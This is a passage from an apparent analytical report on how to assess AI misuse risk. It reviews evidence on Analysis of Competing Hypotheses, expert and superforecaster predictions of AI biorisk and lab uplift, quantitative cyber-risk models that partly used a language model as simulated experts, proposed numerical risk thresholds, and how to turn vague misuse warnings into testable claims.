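5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on how one reads a few critical items.
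7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name indicators to watch for.

The aluminium tubes make a convenient example. These ratings are illustrative and run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).

| Evidence | Tubes for centrifuges | Tubes for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes could be used in centrifuges | +2 | 0 |
| Iraq had hidden nuclear work before | +1 | 0 |
| Iraq said the tubes were for rockets | +1 | +1 |
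| The tubes matched those in Iraq's declared rockets | −2 | +2 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | 0 |

The analyst discards Iraq's statement at step 4, because Iraq would have said the same thing whichever explanation was true. Only the match with the rockets counts against a hypothesis, so the rocket explanation ranks first. The matrix makes the analyst consider the evidence that most agencies set aside in 2002. But an analyst who believed that Iraq had copied its rockets as a disguise could change the −2 to 0, making the two explanations tie, and ACH has no rule for deciding which rating is right.

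The scoring has other problems. Because only negative ratings count, a hypothesis with a great deal of strong support and one serious contradiction (−2) ranks below a hypothesis with almost no support and one mild contradiction (−1). The reasoning resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that a single black swan refutes "all swans are white" while no number of white ones can prove it. Few intelligence questions are like that, because one awkward fact rarely rules out a claim about a particular country or group. ACH also has no place for how likely each hypothesis was at the start. Bayes' rule includes both things:

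odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true ÷ its chance if the second is true)

Suppose an analyst first thought the tubes were three times as likely to be for centrifuges as for rockets, then decided that the match in size and material was ten times as likely if they were for rockets as if they were for centrifuges. The odds for centrifuges become 3 × 1/10, or 0.3, which is a probability of 23 percent. Other people can see how each number affects the answer and can dispute either one.

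### How ACH performed in tests

In the most direct test, researchers randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, either to learn and use ACH or to work as they liked. The analysts read about a region with four tribes that made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of its population. They learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of these a detained man had. They then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Bayes' rule gives 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent if the characteristics are independent.

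| Measure | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between the rated and the actual usefulness of each clue | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The analysts who used ACH had larger errors on average, but chance could explain the difference. The 95 percent interval runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. Both groups did only a little better than random guessing, which would have been off by 33 points. ACH clearly helped analysts recognise which clues were informative, but this did not improve their estimates.

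The test compared ACH with ordinary practice less cleanly than its design suggests. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the same 50 analysts' written work and found that those trained in ACH had not followed all of its steps. Most of them counted supporting evidence as well as contradictions, and 80 percent of the untrained group drew up a similar matrix without being asked. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. The team published its analyses of accuracy and written work separately, but both cover the same analysts, so counting them as two confirmations would repeat the error that the WMD Commission found in the President's briefings.

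Real intelligence rarely comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave participants vaguer evidence. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, without selecting for experience as an analyst, and asked them to judge in six cases whether a suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants whose reliability varied. The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence.

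ACH did not help on any of these tests. The six cases formed three pairs with the same structure but different details, so a consistent person would have given matching answers within each pair. Answers within a pair differed by an average of 22 percentage points with ACH and 18 without it, a gap close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. People using ACH also gave weight to worthless evidence. Information they had rated as no better than a coin toss moved their scores about a third as much as information they had rated as certain.

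Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which ACH users rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the error. This is a serious weakness for AI threat assessments. They often draw on several papers that cite the same benchmark or demonstration, and each paper would get its own row in the matrix.

Six experiments have tested Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), and they show little or no overall benefit to judgment and possibly some harm. An early trial had only 24 participants. In a later trial of 191 law students, only about a third of those taught ACH reported using its matrix. The experiments provide little evidence about highly experienced analysts.

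Later experiments give reason to doubt that the matrix used in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) has the best layout, and that the problem it was meant to solve is common among analysts. Researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence in different layouts. People relied on supporting evidence alone less often when the hypotheses were in rows than when they were in columns, as in ACH, or when the evidence was in ordinary text. The researchers then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and cadets who had no training in ACH. Two-thirds weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, and 19 percent relied on supporting evidence alone. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with a third of the nine or so who looked only at contradictions, as ACH recommends.

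### What did improve accuracy

Simple arithmetic worked better than ACH. The British analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent but usually came to much more. Suppose someone gives 30, 40, 50 and 40 percent, a total of 160. Dividing each figure by 1.6 gives about 19, 25, 31 and 25, which total 100. The researchers used a slightly different method to make every analyst's figures total 100 percent, and the average error fell from 23 points to 15. Simple division would have cut it to 13.

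Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts reduced the error further, to 9 points. Most of that gain came from averaging just two or three people. Some of it was mechanical, because averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and random numbers improved by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes, which it did not do for random numbers, so the analysts' answers contained some shared knowledge that individual errors had hidden. Averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares, so it would not have helped if every analyst had trusted Curveball.

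These corrections also require numbers. An agency that publishes only a narrative, or says only that something "could" happen, has nothing to adjust or average. Recalibration, in which an organisation corrects analysts' forecasts for a bias shown by their past record, also requires numbers because the organisation must first record forecasts and check them against events.

### The case for structured techniques

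Supporters of ACH reply that analysts, unlike people solving laboratory puzzles, seldom receive exact frequencies or a complete list of hypotheses. A US government handbook also recommends ACH chiefly for sorting through large amounts of data, which a puzzle with 12 clues does not test. Researchers answer that a method that fails on an easy, well-defined problem is unlikely to do better on a hard one. This doesn't quite follow, because a matrix that is no help with 12 clues might be useful with 200, when people start to forget things. But supporters would need evidence for this, and the handbook cites none.

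Supporters also argue that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities. The British experiment also measured ranking, and found no significant difference between analysts who used ACH and those who didn't. A more common defence is that structured techniques do no harm and must be better than unaided intuition. The results make the claim of no harm doubtful, and most of the analysts without ACH didn't rely on intuition alone, because they organised the evidence themselves.

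Heuer's argument about teamwork is stronger. He thought a matrix would help analysts from different specialties combine their knowledge and find exactly where they disagreed. The experiments did not test this, because the participants worked alone. In the tubes example, two analysts could discover in a minute that they disagreed about only one rating. That would be useful even if neither became more accurate, because they would know what to investigate next. This is a reason to use a matrix to record an argument, without the scoring.

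### Applying this to AI

The analysts of 2002 had no embassy in Baghdad and often worked with sources at a distance, but an AI developer can run a model on many of the steps in question. When a claim concerns what a model can do, a safe test is usually worth more than an elaborate comparison of hypotheses. The directive's rules on sources and assumptions still apply to the test, because its result may depend on the safeguards, the time allowed and the absence of defenders. The rule on the age of sources matters more for AI than for most intelligence subjects, because a reassuring result can go out of date within months.

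Nobody can test an adversary's intentions in this way. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and wrote a 900-page history, but could not establish why the Soviet leadership had wanted the weapons or whom it planned to use them against. Hoffman (2010) describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated the cover-up, but they became public about twenty years after the events. In Iraq, only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to destroy stocks. A small group planning to misuse AI could keep its plans just as secret, and would not need a large complex of buildings. Assumptions about who would try, and how often, are therefore likely to remain linchpins in AI threat assessments, however good the tests of models become.

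The independence requirement is harder to apply to AI assessments. American intelligence agencies do not make policy recommendations, and the directive forbids analysts to shape a judgment to favour a policy. Many of the organisations that assess AI threats also sell models, campaign for regulation or compete for research funding. Their knowledge is often too valuable to ignore, and an interest in the outcome doesn't make a claim false. But the directive requires analysts to tell readers about a source's motives, and an AI assessment can do this in a sentence about who paid for the work and what they want governments to do.

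## How reliable are forecasts and numerical risk estimates?

Testing a model cannot show how many people will try to misuse it, so analysts often ask experts to estimate the risk numerically. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions), to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3 percent, a rate of about one such epidemic every 330 years. The experts' median estimate rose to 1.5 percent when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark about troubleshooting experiments.

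Most respondents did not expect AI to do that well until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, adds in its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, that AI had probably met a second of the study's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

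The fivefold rise in risk is harder to check. Taken literally, it implies that the estimate should have risen to about 1.5 percent once o3 passed the test. But when the institute surveyed a new group after o3's result, the median was again 0.3 percent, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Because different people answered, this doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent. Someone who expects a capability in 2035 but is asked to imagine it arriving in 2026 may also imagine AI advancing quickly in every field, and raise their risk estimate partly for that reason. This makes such a conditional forecast poor evidence of how much a single capability adds to the risk.

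Another pair of answers looks odd. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, slightly below the figure for a good test score. With so few respondents, the difference may be due to chance, but one would expect the first figure to be clearly higher, because making a virus is much closer to causing an epidemic than answering test questions is.

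The same experts thought safeguards would lower the risk. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent when they also assumed that two measures were in place. Developers would keep the most advanced models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round safeguards, and the law would require companies selling synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Nobody has tested this estimate against events either.

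### A forecast that could be checked

The institute's second study compared forecasts with a known result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main result of the Active Site trial, in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

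| Median forecast of the share completing all three tasks | Internet alone | AI and internet | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. (The last column compares the two medians, which is not quite the same as the median of each person's predicted difference.)

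Part of the apparent error is due to chance, since only nine people in the trial finished. The true completion rate with the internet alone could be from about 3 to 15 percent, so the overall forecast of 12 percent may have been right. With AI, the plausible range is about 2 to 13 percent, far below the forecast of 27 percent. As a group, the respondents judged unaided novices fairly well and mainly overestimated how much AI would help. The virologists expected a fairly modest gain from AI but thought that nearly a third of novices would succeed without it, perhaps because people who find a technique routine forget how hard it was to learn.

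Parry and colleagues are cautious about concluding that superforecasters are better than specialists at this kind of question, and the statistics justify even more caution. They compared the virologists with everyone else, and the superforecasters with all the experts, on both forecasts. None of the four differences was statistically significant, with P values from 0.065 to 0.727. When they repeatedly resampled the respondents, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75 percent of the samples. They call this order robust, but it is suggestive at best because it might have changed in up to a quarter of the samples.

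The forecasts also covered only one trial. Its results were all low numbers, so a group that habitually guesses low would have looked skilful. To separate skill from habit, researchers would need the same people to predict the results of many trials, including some in which AI helped a lot.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the result and answered again. Asked about the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That change is small compared with the original disagreement, in which the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

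A small change may be reasonable, because the question covered accidents as well as attacks, and a novice's skill with cell cultures has little bearing on whether a professional laboratory leaks. Respondents had also estimated the outbreak risk if a future trial found that 25 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 percent of the internet group. Their median estimate was 0.7 percent, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk they predicted.

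The answers were also much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that seeing the trial result and one another's forecasts had built consensus. But people who see one another's answers tend to converge whether or not the evidence is good, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of the trial result.

Respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7 percent in 2026, rising to 11 percent in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts were between 6 and 7.5 percent, or about five people in a group of 77 novices. Having overestimated AI once, the forecasters now seem to be staying very close to the only result they have. That looks risky because models from 2026 already avoid several of the mistakes that misled the first participants.

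The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Respondents underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, and overestimated how much AI of about that standard would help a beginner in the lab, at least in 2025. Both errors could come from assuming that passing the test required most of a working virologist's skills, which would make it a distant milestone and a dangerous one. An analyst therefore can't correct expert estimates by shifting them all in the same direction, because the correction depends on whether the question concerns a model's test score or its effect on people.

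### The tournament's record

A larger set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

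Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. Superforecasters, who gave the lowest forecasts, were therefore less accurate than experts on these questions, although they were the most accurate group on the Active Site trial, where AI did badly. This is what one would expect if superforecasters simply lean towards low numbers on AI, but four related questions and one trial are not enough to establish that.

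Forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024, so they did not underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group was no more accurate than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would predict a sudden break badly. Still, they take almost no effort to apply, and without a trend line for comparison, readers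 of an AI misuse forecast can't tell what the forecaster's judgment has added.

Combining forecasts improved accuracy, as averaging did for the British intelligence analysts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. It may have slightly outperformed a forecast of no change, but not one that extended the existing trend.

In the tournament, a good record on short-term questions did not identify the people to trust about catastrophes, because the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

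The forecasts about biological risk show that a precise figure may have little support. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that the biorisk experts' median estimate for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.01 percent. Only 14 participants counted as biorisk experts, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. The experts also gave a higher probability than the superforecasters that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1 percent of humanity, yet they predicted fewer biological attacks killing over 100,000 people. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the specific ways such a disaster could happen. The experts may instead have had in mind a route that the questions left out.

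Participants disagreed about which historical rate to start from. Some wanted to count only confirmed attacks with biological weapons, and others wanted to include suspected attacks, failed attempts, or cases in which someone would have used such a weapon if they could have obtained one. Most counted only events that would have satisfied the question, which usually gave a starting rate of zero. Each choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which one the forecaster made.

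### How a risk model turns judgments into dollars

A single overall estimate does not show any of this reasoning, but risk modelling breaks the estimate into parts that other people can inspect. The most detailed public example for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, in which the research organisation SaferAI and outside specialists built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies four estimated factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. Simpler risk models combine the first two into the frequency of attacks.

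The team first chose its scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. It dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic or had little historical precedent, and those where it expected AI to make a negligible difference. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets.

It then estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, drawing on reports from police, government agencies and security companies. This baseline is less reliable than it may appear, because attackers publish little about their work and almost nothing about their failures, victims often keep quiet, and sources give widely different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each baseline model. The team acknowledges that showing reviewers a finished model may have biased them towards its figures.

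Next, the team chose two benchmarks as indicators of AI ability that it could link to the factors. Cybench has 40 security puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The team ordered the tasks by difficulty so that an expert could answer questions such as how many groups would attempt a particular attack if AI could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

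The team got those answers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgments. It used a version of the Delphi method, as RAND did to score its teams' attack plans. For every factor and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They also wrote down their reasons. After a workshop led by superforecasters, the experts revised their figures in private. Discussion can bring out facts that only one person knows, and private revision makes it easier to disagree with a dominant colleague.

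The procedure takes a lot of expert effort. For just one model, of ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to provide 50 such sets of estimates. The team approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part worked only on that model.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible losses. Each run uses only one expert's ranges, so the results preserve the differences between experts.

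The simulation matters because multiplying everyone's best guesses would give the wrong average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used a curve whose mean is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert thinks 20 groups most likely, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 120, the mean is (10 + 4 × 20 + 120) ÷ 6, or 35. If the range for damage is lopsided in the same way, and the two factors are independent, the expected loss is about three times what the best guesses imply. The high end of each range, which experts know least about, therefore strongly affects the answer. In the ransomware model, extreme values raised the average loss so much that it was higher than three-quarters of the results.

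### What the nine models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. None of the four factors was consistently the main cause. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase, but neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI.

The seven-out-of-nine result partly reflects how the team built the models, because the team had already excluded scenarios in which it expected AI to make little difference. The evidence for the phishing result is also indirect, because neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimates had to assume that a model's skill at finding software flaws is some guide to its skill at writing persuasive emails.

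The estimates for the two exceptions, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, are no more reliable. Estimated risk fell in these cases, partly on the reasoning that unreliable AI would hinder attackers. Part of the fall was an artefact of the ranges' shapes. The baseline ranges were lopsided, with a long tail of high values, while the ranges for the AI case tended to be narrower and more symmetrical. That lowers the mean even if nobody believes that attackers have become less dangerous.

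In the ransomware model, the nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their estimates of the number of attackers or the damage per attack varied widely, and varied more as the AI they had to imagine became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent, whereas the number of attackers has no upper limit. But the experts also had the least information about these quantities. One expert apparently ignored the baseline figure and gave a value a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

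The team recommends against using its exact figures for decisions and presents them as a starting point for criticism. It thinks comparisons between risks are more reliable, which is often true of models because comparing two scenarios cancels out an error common to both. These comparisons still need some care, because an error in the shape of one scenario's ranges was enough to turn an increase into a decrease. The models also leave out new defences that companies might adopt, and assume that attackers can get past an AI system's safeguards.

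The estimates are also out of date. The study's "best AI" could solve 55 percent of the Cybench tasks and 12.5 percent of the BountyBench tasks. A year later, OpenAI's models were taking over a hardened simulated network without help. The study also estimated the risks from AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. That case is probably more relevant now, and its estimated risks were significantly higher.

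### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, the team replaced the human experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five specialists with different backgrounds. Otherwise, the team would have needed thousands more human estimates. One human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

Both humans and the language model worked on the ransomware model, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70 percent. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If one set is 70 percent lower for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage, the product is about 37 times lower. In the actual comparison, the human estimates of the increase in risk could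 be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

The simulated experts may still have been more accurate. People overestimated how much AI would help novices in the Active Site trial, and the human experts here may have overestimated how much it helps criminals. Without data on actual losses, nobody can tell which set of estimates is closer to the truth.

Some of the simulated experts' answers were clearly faulty. They sometimes predicted less risk from a more capable AI, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. They also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this agreement adds little evidence because one language model played all five characters, which therefore share its training and blind spots. A second round of estimates did not improve the results. The team expects language models to become a regular part of expert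 elicitation as their forecasting improves. A better model might well give more coherent answers, but a fair test of its accuracy would still need questions with known outcomes.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Numbers would be particularly useful for deciding when a risk is too high. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where US rules require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do instead of on how much harm may follow. Regulators have not specified how to estimate risk. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues found after their workshop that there is no consensus on what that is.

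In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a 2026 paper from a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues want risk limits to be numerical, "so that we know when we are approaching them". They suggest calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each circle represents an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. Analysts can enter a new test result at one point and recalculate everything that depends on it. The paper uses phishing as a case study and does not propose a final limit.

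A tiny network with invented numbers shows how this would work. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can write convincing, personalised scam emails in bulk. If it can, they put the chance that yearly losses will pass some agreed amount at 40 percent, and if it can't, at 10 percent. The overall chance is:

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19

Red-teamers then test the model, and it succeeds at the task. A capable model succeeds 90 percent of the time and an incapable one 20 percent of the time, so Bayes' rule raises the chance that this model is capable from 30 to 66 percent. The chance of excessive losses rises to about 30 percent. If the regulator's limit were 25 percent, this one test would push the model over it.

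The network's calculation is transparent and easy to update, which improves on a panel's general impression. But it doesn't make the 40 percent figure more accurate, and the red team's test has no bearing on that figure, which depends on criminals, victims and banks. If the right figure were 25 percent, the final answer would be 20 percent and the model would pass.

Another proposal, from Anterola and colleagues, would translate companies' differing limits into expected harm. It also adjusts for how a developer releases a model, with a higher estimate if anyone can download it and a lower one if only approved customers can use it. The authors describe all the parameter values in their model of cyber risk as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. They decided that the evidence on biological risk was too thin to support any number.

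The cyber case has more data, but the estimates are still imprecise. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophe partly as more than $1 billion of damage. That is 0.2 percent of the central estimate, so an increase of that size would be undetectable in the yearly total. The laws concern the harm from a catastrophe, not the annual global cost of cybercrime, and Anterola and colleagues warn that the figures are not directly comparable. A limit of this kind might be enforceable for a single large incident that investigators can trace, but not for a general rise in cybercrime.

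Aviation also has sources of evidence that AI lacks. Engineers can test a component thousands of times, and airlines log enough flight hours for rare failures to show up. A limit of one in a billion is meaningful in aviation because people can gather evidence about it.

### Do the numbers mislead?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, AI as Normal Technology, July 2024). They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or having a good record of judgment.

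Insurers estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents. Astronomers use theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rate of enormous ones. Extinction from AI has no similar past events and no such theory, so the only remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this record can't justify an estimate either, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes forecasters who exaggerate a very rare risk.

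They illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who answer questions about events of every degree of likelihood. One always reports the true probability. The other also knows it but never reports less than 1 percent, and so would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. This affects only about 1 percent of the questions and lowers the forecaster's score only slightly on each. Under a common scoring rule, the average difference in score is around one ten-thousandth, while luck makes individual scores vary by thousands of times that. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scores higher.

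That total depends on the set-up. In the example, the two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all of them about events that are not rare. If both answered the same questions, all about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, a rough calculation suggests that about a thousand questions would be enough. So researchers could, with effort, find out which forecasters exaggerate rare risks in general. They would still have to assume that someone who is good at estimating the chance of other rare events, such as dam failures, is also good at estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

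Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described an estimate of 15 percent as a sign of techno-optimism, but Narayanan and Kapoor think an estimate would have to be about a thousand times lower to count as techno-optimism. They add that governments have to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and cannot do so with a number that nobody can explain.

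Among misuse risks, this applies least to common crimes such as ransomware, where there are past events to count, even if the records are poor. It applies much more to epidemics. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent and another at 1.5 percent. The first forecast implies a 97 percent chance of ten years without one, and the second an 86 percent chance, so a decade without such an epidemic would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.13. The fall from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after the Active Site result would be even harder to check. It shows how a group of people changed their minds, which may be worth knowing, but the precision of the figures is not evidence about the actual risk.

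Defenders of numerical estimates usually answer this criticism by saying that people who avoid numbers are still making estimates. An official who calls a risk "negligible" or "serious" has judged its size, but vaguely. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are easier to test. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is nearly impossible to refute, whereas a prediction of a tenfold rise in damage would look wrong within a year or two if losses stayed flat. They also argue that people can see where they disagree when they use numbers. The ransomware model supports this, since experts differed much more about how many attackers there would be than about whether an attack would work, a pattern that an assessment written without numbers could easily have hidden.

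A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises another fair objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary or, as they also claim, likely to make matters worse. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies should not also have to work if the risk is high.

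The two sides are closer than they first appear. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects if the outcome is clear, and they ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence. The SaferAI team publishes much of its reasoning and tells people not to rely on its totals. Neither would defend a survey percentage presented without supporting reasoning. They still disagree about whether publishing a number that everyone knows to be weak does more good by exposing assumptions or more harm because people may repeat it without its caveats. The White Paper on Iraq shows that caveats in the analysts' version can be dropped from the public one, and a number is easier to separate from its caveats than an argument is.

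Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, offers a way to show the uncertainty in a risk estimate. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. But you have positive evidence for only one side in six, and if all three unseen sides have stars, the chance is four in six. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the lower figure *belief* and the higher one *plausibility*, and uses the gap between them as a measure of ignorance.

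A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn describes two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent. One is 25 percent certain that it will happen and 75 percent certain that it won't. The other has almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1 percent and a plausibility of 99.7 percent. A policymaker might want to prepare for a catastrophe in the first case and fund research in the second. Lohn suggests that officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

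Those two questions take little effort to ask, and they would have been useful for most of the estimates described here. The figures they produce will still be personal judgments, though, and experts who struggle to give one reliable number may not do better with two. No one has yet tested Lohn's method with a study like the Active Site trial, in which answers were collected before the result was known.

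## What would it take to validate a claim about combined misuse?

Forecasts of the Active Site trial's results could be proved wrong because the forecasters knew exactly what the trial would measure. Most claims about AI misuse are too vague to test this way. A typical one might read, "AI agents combined with biological design tools could help novices make dangerous pathogens." No result could refute that claim because it doesn't specify which novices, which tools or how much help. Researchers would have to add those details before they could test it.

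### From a warning to a test

The rewriting starts with defining the actor, and "novice" needs both a lower and an upper limit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* required its biology participants to have taken at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a degree in the field.

The claim also has to name the AI system and a date. Models from mid-2025 often gave novices bad laboratory advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models more accurate, so a claim about "AI" in general could be false one year and true the next. The claim should specify the model's version, the tools attached to it and whether its safeguards are on.

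Testing a claim about a combination requires comparing four groups: internet search alone, search plus the agent, search plus the design tool, and search plus both. Without the two single-tool groups, evaluators can't tell whether a good result for the combination came entirely from one of the tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) also recommends running the AI alone on the same task. If the AI does as well without a person, the person is only passing on its output.

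The outcome should be something staff can observe without knowing who had which tools, such as finishing a harmless laboratory exercise in which each step uses the product of the one before. The size of effect that would matter has to come from the threat model, because it depends on how many people would try and how much harm each success would do. The researchers should also write down what result would count against the claim before they collect any data.

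The rewritten claim might read: "Among adults who have taken one or two biology courses and have no laboratory experience, about 5 percent finish a harmless five-step exercise within eight weeks using internet search. Access to agent A and design tool B, as of 1 December 2026 and with safeguards off, raises that share to at least 25 percent. The claim fails if people with both tools do no better than people with only the better one."

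*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for uplift trials, offers a similar template with blanks for the population, the AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the study period. It treats a claim that doesn't fit the template as probably overreaching. The new claim is much narrower than the original, and people worried about pathogens may feel that it no longer addresses their concern. But evidence could show the new claim to be false, and readers can now see how far it differs from the original.

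### Four achievements that people call validation

| Achievement | Nearest example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the components | Separate trials of cell culture, cloning and planning | Whether one person could get through all of them |
| Showing that the proxy resembles the real task | A proposed method, described below | Whether the resemblance extends to the dangerous task |
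| Testing the whole chain | Zero Energy, apart from the initial break-in | How real defenders and other targets would change the result |
| Seeing the predicted effect in the world | The rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks reported in late 2026 | How much of the rise AI caused |

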